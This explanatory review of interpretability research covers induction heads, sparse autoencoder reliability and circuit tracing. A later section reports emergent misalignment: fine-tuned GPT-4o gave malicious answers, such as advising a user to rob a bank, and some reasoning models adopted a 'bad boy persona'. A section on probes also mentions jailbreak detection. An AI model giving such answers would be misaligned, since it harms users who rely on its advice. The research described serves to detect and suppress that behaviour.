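Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest transformers and left out the MLPs, which they understood much less well. Without attention layers, a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also copy earlier tokens, and 10 of the 12 heads in one such model did so. But these heads make an earlier token more likely wherever it might plausibly fit, without using what came before it when it last appeared.

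In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads can use the output of the first layer's heads. Elhage and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly each pair of heads was connected, and subtracted the amount they would expect from random matrices. In the model they analysed, the only substantial connections ran from one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, to the keys of a few second-layer heads. A software bug caused an error in the published diagram of these connections, which they later corrected. They then found that, in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next. This was data-first work, because they found the connections before anyone had proposed what they were for.

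On a sequence such as A B … A, the two heads work together as follows.

1. At B, the previous-token head attends one position back and copies the identity of A into B's residual stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head copied, so the key at B represents A. The query and key match, and the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

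One layer is not enough for this, because the key at B would then depend only on B.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together does not help. The heads still attended to the right tokens. The weights also fitted the explanation. If a head matches and copies identical tokens, the matrices for both steps should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that each token raises its own score. All the induction heads had strongly positive values for both. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong connections, but this did not guarantee the result, because a strong connection could equally have had negative eigenvalues.

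Another kind of induction head, found in GPT-2, relies on an earlier head that finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then attends to the next position.

### The claim about in-context learning

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, which is the use of information in the prompt without changing the weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss (its prediction error) was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Because they could not reverse-engineer large models, they defined induction heads by behaviour, as heads that, in a repeated random sequence, attend to the earlier copy of the expected next token and raise that token's predicted probability.

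They gave six lines of evidence.

1. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. In models with more than one layer, both increased abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which Olsson and colleagues call a phase change. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. One-layer models developed neither.
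2. Changing the architecture moved both. Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it, so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier in training.
3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, almost all of it seemed to come from these heads.
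4. Some heads that copied random tokens also did more abstract things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the words are a month or a colour and an animal or a fruit. About 65 per cent of its attention from the colon went to earlier lines of the right type.
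5. In small models, the weights explain how the heads work and why they should improve later predictions.
6. Small and large models looked alike on all the measures that Olsson and colleagues could compare, so they may use the same mechanism.

Individual predictions also changed in ways consistent with induction heads. During the phase change, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" in the Harry Potter passage but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

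Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports more than 50,000 ablations (experiments that remove a component), but none on the large models. The paper also notes that the phase change might be the point when a model first learns to combine heads from different layers, in which case other mechanisms could form at the same time.

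Later experiments on small artificial tasks support the link between induction heads and the phase change. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a transformer to 19 quantities and tracks them through training. Three of them, which together make up an induction head, grew as the loss fell. When the researchers trained the model with only those three, the head emerged slightly sooner. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), induction circuits also formed as the loss suddenly dropped. But both tasks can be solved by induction, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much ordinary language prediction depends on it.

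### Do the same heads form in other models?

Induction heads have replicated very well across models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978 for attending to the expected token, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The causal evidence is less clear, because removing the MLP in the same layer affected copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the effect was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head.

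Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. He suggests five ways in which they could correspond:

- function: the components do the same thing
- development: they form at a similar point in training
- position: they are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth
- relation: they interact with other components in the same way
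- configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

He argues that induction heads do well on the first four. One reason he gives is that researchers defined their function in terms of tokens, which the model works with directly, rather than human concepts. Another is that finding repeated sequences helps predict the next token. The second reason could also apply to a theory-first finding, if the theory described something useful for prediction.

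Trott compared the development and position of previous-token heads across nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Their positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so his results do not show that they played the same role in each run.

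In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all attention heads across up to 50 training runs for each of 26 architectures, matching each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the heads more consistent. These results don't contradict the evidence that induction heads recur, because heads with different patterns could still serve the same function. But they are a good reason not to expect a circuit diagram from one model to apply head by head to another.

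### Function-vector heads

The claim about in-context learning has held up less well. "In-context learning" also refers to few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". An induction head that copies literally can't supply this answer, because "late" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Function-vector heads offer another explanation. Their outputs carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes how inserting the antonym vector into a prompt with no antonym examples can make a model produce an antonym.

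Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

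The two sets of heads were mostly different. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of each kind did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that carried function vectors.

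To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads of one kind but kept the top 2 per cent of the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

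The results were different for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished this meaning of in-context learning from few-shot learning and chosen to measure loss, which they expected to correlate with few-shot performance on average. Later researchers often treated their result as an explanation of few-shot learning. This was confirmation-driven overreach, because ablating only induction heads could not reveal that a correlated set of heads was responsible.

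The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads by their attention patterns. They used different tasks for selection and testing, but both sets of tasks measured few-shot performance. This could exaggerate the importance of function-vector heads, though it would not explain why removing induction heads had so little effect.

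In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, which fits this idea. The heads might instead combine both mechanisms, but then removing function-vector heads with low induction scores should have had a smaller effect than it did.

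*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model, HAPAX, that developed function-vector heads even though its training gave it less incentive to copy repeated text. Strong induction may therefore not be a necessary stepping stone to these heads, though a weaker form could still help.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) repeated the ablations on three newly trained 3-billion-parameter models: a standard transformer, a grown model that started with four layers and gained more by duplicating them, and a looped model that used the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the loss measure more. This is good independent support for the distinction. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than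 the standard one did on both measures, so the balance also depends on how a model gets its depth. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models work against the correct answer, so removing a whole group of heads shows only the group's net effect. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), suppressing the formation of induction heads during training made in-context learning worse, and encouraging their formation made it better. The paper presents this as direct causal evidence, but it measures in-context learning by loss, so the result does not conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's.

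Induction heads clearly contribute to in-context learning, but the evidence suggests they are not the main cause of few-shot learning in larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, limits its causal claim to attention-only models and says the mechanism in larger models is more complex.

### A model of human memory, applied afterwards

In free-recall experiments, people study a list of words and then name them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall others that were near it on the list, more often those after it than before it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compared induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, a psychological account of this pattern.

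In CMR, each word becomes associated with a slowly changing context. At word i, the context is

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βcᵢ

where cᵢ is the context that the word itself brings to mind, β sets how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its length at 1. If β is 0.6 and the words are unrelated, ρ is 0.8. The similarity between two contexts is then 0.8 one word apart, 0.64 two words apart and 0.51 three words apart. Recalling a word brings back its context, which also partly matches the contexts of its neighbours. The word itself is part of the context only for the words that came after it, which gives those words an advantage.

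Ji-An and colleagues showed that these steps resemble the position-based induction heads in GPT-2. One step retrieves the context in which a word appeared before, and the next uses that context to retrieve another word. If the parallel holds, a head's attention should peak just after the earlier copy of the current token and fall off gradually on both sides, with more attention to later tokens than to earlier ones.

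They tested this by fitting CMR to the attention scores of heads in 12 models. For the top induction heads, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. But CMR can also describe plain induction. If β is 1, the context stored with each word can be just the word before it, so the model always recalls the next word. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for human-like memory unless CMR also does better than a simple peak at the next token. The fitted values of β are more informative, since they were high but below 1, in a range similar to that for people.

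Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10 per cent of heads that fitted CMR best. In most models, this reduced in-context learning, as measured by loss, more than removing random heads did. They acknowledge that some other property of these heads might be responsible.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested whether the models' outputs show the human pattern. They gave models from four families a list of 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle, and recorded the probability of each of the other words coming next. They averaged the results over 5,000 orderings to remove the effects of meaning. People would be most likely to recall the word after the repeated one in the list, then the word before it, then words two places away. Most models showed a sharp peak at the word after it and almost no increase for its other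 neighbours. Llama's probabilities were nearly flat, and the base version of Mistral tended to repeat the same word again.

Bajaj and colleagues then tested whether induction heads help models recall a list in order. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. The table shows the percentage of times the assistant versions of two models followed a letter with the correct next one.

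| Heads removed | Llama, induction heads | Llama, random heads | Qwen, induction heads | Qwen, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| 50 | 28 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 12 | 21 | 25 | 0 |

With 50 heads removed, the effect was clearly specific to induction heads. With 100 removed, both models did badly whichever heads were missing.

The two studies are compatible because Ji-An and colleagues fitted raw attention scores, which the model exponentiates before using them. A raw score that is 5 points higher gives a token about 150 times as much attention, so a gradual slope in the scores can become a sharp peak in the output. Unlike plain induction, CMR predicts a higher probability for the next word's neighbours, but Bajaj and colleagues found almost no sign of this in the models' output.

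## Sparse autoencoder features and the circuits built from them

Researchers found induction heads in models without MLPs. MLP neurons are hard to interpret one by one, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions in the activations instead. SAEs are a popular data-first tool, but researchers who had hoped they would work have run some of the toughest tests of them.

### What the equations assume

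An SAE's decoder rebuilds an activation vector x as the sum x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and its encoder computes the coefficients f from x:

f = σ(Ex + c)

Here E is a matrix, b and c are constant vectors, and each direction d has length 1. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero and allows none to be negative. Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

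The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the original design, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The TopK design drops the second term and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The dictionary usually has 16 to 64 times as many directions as the activation vector has dimensions.

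Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the basic premise as a belief that minimising this loss will recover the directions the network uses. For that to work, the network's features must be linear and sparse, and each must occupy a single direction. The researcher also has to choose the dictionary size and how many features may be active.

Even if the network meets these conditions, the loss can be lower for the wrong answer. Suppose a network has two features at right angles that are always active together, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate entry for each reconstructs them perfectly and has a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with one entry halfway between them also reconstructs them perfectly, with a coefficient of √2, but its penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, even if later layers use the two originals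 for different purposes.

Another known fault is feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may not activate on "lion" because the specific one already covers that word, so someone relying on the general feature's label would wrongly expect it to activate there.

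### Features by the million

Two papers from Anthropic made SAEs popular. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues split the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified the feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model this way and then check, for example, that the model would never lie.

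Millions of features are too many for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini writes a short description of a feature based on up to 15 passages that strongly activate it. A second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the feature, when half of them do. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

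A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but it does not show that the network uses the feature or even learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the randomized models' activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the labels scored close to chance.

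Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023, and their scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for small random models than for their trained counterparts, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The labels for the random networks could still be correct. A random network processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract. In the random models, features mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens, a difference that the average score does not reflect.

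### The same data, different features

If SAEs recover a network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if both their encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42 per cent of features were shared in Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

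Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had good labels, such as "abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases", which scored 0.87. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, although they should overlap more if they were converging on a fixed list. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

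Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. About 52 per cent were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Among unstable features, 38.9 per cent had labels that mentioned substrings (fragments of words), compared with 11.3 per cent of stable features.

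The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned a similar subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many different sets of directions can describe the same subspace equally well, and the random seed determines which set an SAE learns. They built an artificial example in 32 dimensions in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, while the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Something similar could happen with the weekday circle, which also lies in a plane. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, so the match between runs is less striking than in the artificial example.

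The design of the SAE also affected the results. The table shows results in per cent for GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity. "Variance explained" measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

| Design | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
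| TopK | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |

The most stable design reconstructed the activations worst. Longer training reduced the unstable share of TopK features only to about 8 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced instability further by pooling features from many SAEs, starting a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and training it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

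Stability is better than the labels at distinguishing a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although labels could still score highly. But a feature can be stable even if the network doesn't use it. The merged feature in the earlier example would appear in every run, because it always gives a lower loss.

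### Tests with known answers and random parts

Korznikov and colleagues directly tested whether SAEs recover features by creating activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. They then gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the artificial features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones), recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the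 most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, so these percentages do not apply to language models.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions on real activations. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing test classifies texts using only the single most informative feature, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test measures whether one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

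| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 to the SAEs' 0.72 on probing and 0.73 to their 0.72 on editing. Those two baseline scores come from different versions of the baseline, and none of the three versions matches the trained SAE on every test. Across all the models and layers in the appendix, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

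The version with directions "close to" random ones also had considerable room to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so a direction of length 1 could have a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and 0.6 perpendicular to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the perpendicular component to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

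The gaps are still surprisingly small, given how much of each baseline is random. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. The editing test also trains a mask to select which features to swap, so some of its success may come from the mask. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests without passing a verdict on SAEs, and their results don't justify one.

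### Detecting concepts that researchers already know

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether SAE features make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They expected features to help most when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, because these problems should affect a probe that uses a handful of meaningful concepts less than one that uses thousands of raw activation values.

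The best of several ordinary methods was chosen for each task using validation data, and the choice was then repeated with SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes did not improve average test results, whether examples were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. SAE probes also gave no advantage in a direct comparison on mislabelled data. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

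SAE probes that used only a text's last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of tasks. This rose to a promising 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked" several times by such results, which disappeared when they found a stronger baseline.

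They also found that a feature's label can be wrong or too broad. One feature picked out Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English, so it ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 99 per cent of the time. In French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

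Google DeepMind deprioritised SAEs partly because of results on a task of more practical importance, detecting harmful requests. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them with others. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

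Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in an online discussion that this does not test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into the model's concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own tests. The objection is strong because "harmful" may depend on many concepts at once, and a linear probe learns the experimenter's definition directly from labelled examples. But Smith and colleagues also cited failed attempts at other tasks, known faults such as absorption, and the small number of successes SAEs had had against good baselines.

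They found SAEs more useful for checking data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before training the probes, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own datasets through SAE features, but showed that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

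These results suggest a different role for SAEs, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) state in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Unlike a probe, an SAE does not need a concept chosen in advance, so an SAE that does worse than a probe at detecting harmful requests may still find something unexpected.

Marks instead sees most of the value in controlling a known concept without data that isolates it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues traced circuits of SAE features in a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. Without using examples labelled by gender, they made the classifier rely less on gender by removing the features that seemed to concern it. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also did well on this task, which makes the result weaker evidence for his view.

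### The "toxic persona"

The best-known discovery with an SAE concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

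Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer.

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much each feature's average activation changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most, averaged over nine misaligned versions of the model.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.
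4. They then examined the texts that activated those ten.

The strongest was feature 10, named for having the tenth-largest increase in activation. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers. Its change in activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the fine-tuning domains examined. Its activation rose even when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions.

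Wang and colleagues named one feature "toxic persona" because the passages that activated it most were mainly toxic remarks by morally questionable characters, and because it also responded strongly to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, including their other behaviour.

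Some evidence for this does not depend on the SAE. Wang and colleagues rewarded some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, for giving bad answers. Afterwards, the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". But the toxic persona is not the whole explanation. Steering towards it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Steering towards another feature, for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. Six of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, some only loosely.

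The researchers did not design the search to look for characters, so the discovery was data-first in that sense. But they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, and had questions that elicited it and a model to grade the answers. They partly removed this help by repeating the first step on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased most. The researchers still needed the grader to find out which features caused misalignment, and they note that an unknown problem would be harder to find.

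### Naming the features

Interpretation comes in at the last step, when a person or a language model reads the top examples and chooses a name. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, two sources of evidence suggested different names for the same feature. The study selected features by their estimated effect on an answer instead of by how much their activation had changed. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is

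effect ≈ −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the model's activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient, which measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with a. The effect is large if the feature is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. Among the top 100 features chosen this way, more could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than among the 100 whose activation had changed most.

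The same feature ranked first for emergent misalignment and for a model's endorsement of users' beliefs when it should not have endorsed them. Steering towards the feature increased misalignment by 53 per cent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 per cent. GPT-5 described the feature as "long-form political argumentation" based on the passages that activated it most, but as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary" based on the text the model produced under steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. Someone who saw only the first description would probably have dismissed the feature as irrelevant to misalignment.

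OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that became less active in misaligned models. Adding back the feature whose activity fell most was also the most effective way to restore good behaviour, bringing the misalignment score below 1 per cent. The researchers call this feature the "assistant persona", although their list of features describes it as "explanatory content". Emergent misalignment may therefore involve losing a helpful persona as much as gaining a toxic one, or it may involve changes in style that "persona" describes only loosely. Researchers could test between these explanations by steering with features for explanatory writing that has nothing to do with an assistant.

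*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* followed up OpenAI's search in models that anyone can download. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a single direction without an SAE, by comparing average activations in a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B. Removing that direction also reduced misalignment in versions fine-tuned on other data, so a simple comparison was enough to find a direction that controls the behaviour. The SAE added a set of narrower features with examples attached, which suggested that characters and sarcasm were involved.

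### Planning a rhyme

An SAE trained on one layer does not show how its features arise from features in earlier layers. Anthropic's circuit tracing addresses this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. The researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for one prompt. Each feature's direct effect on later features is then linear, so they can calculate it and draw a graph of the features that led to an output. They remove the weaker connections, group similar features by hand, and test the explanation by intervening on the original model.

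Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. One of their prompts was the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". If the model had written most of that line before selecting a rhyme, features for possible rhymes should have become active only near the end.

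Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features could have been active only because the model had just read "grab it". But when they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it". The planned word therefore affected the words before it as well as the ending.

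Researchers also named these features from examples, but a wrong name would have been easier to notice here than in the persona study. If a feature represents "rabbit", changing it should change a particular word in the poem, which anyone can check. The name "toxic persona" leads to a less specific prediction, and several other names would lead to the same one.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It does not explain how the model decides where to attend, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their random baselines on transcoders, so it is unclear how transcoders would compare with them.

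Smaller open models vary in how they plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task but sometimes planned when writing code. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models planned more often on simple tasks. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. The interventions on Claude are good evidence that it plans its rhymes, but a model can evidently write rhymes without planning them.

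## Null models and other checks against false findings

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 tests on noise will give about 50.

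Another problem in brain imaging survives any such correction. The psychologist Russell Poldrack examined it in 2006 under the name reverse inference, which is the step from "this region is active" to "this mental faculty is at work". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a region is active in 80 per cent of experiments that frighten people and 40 per cent of those that do not. If half of all experiments frighten people, the probability of fear when the region is active is

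(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

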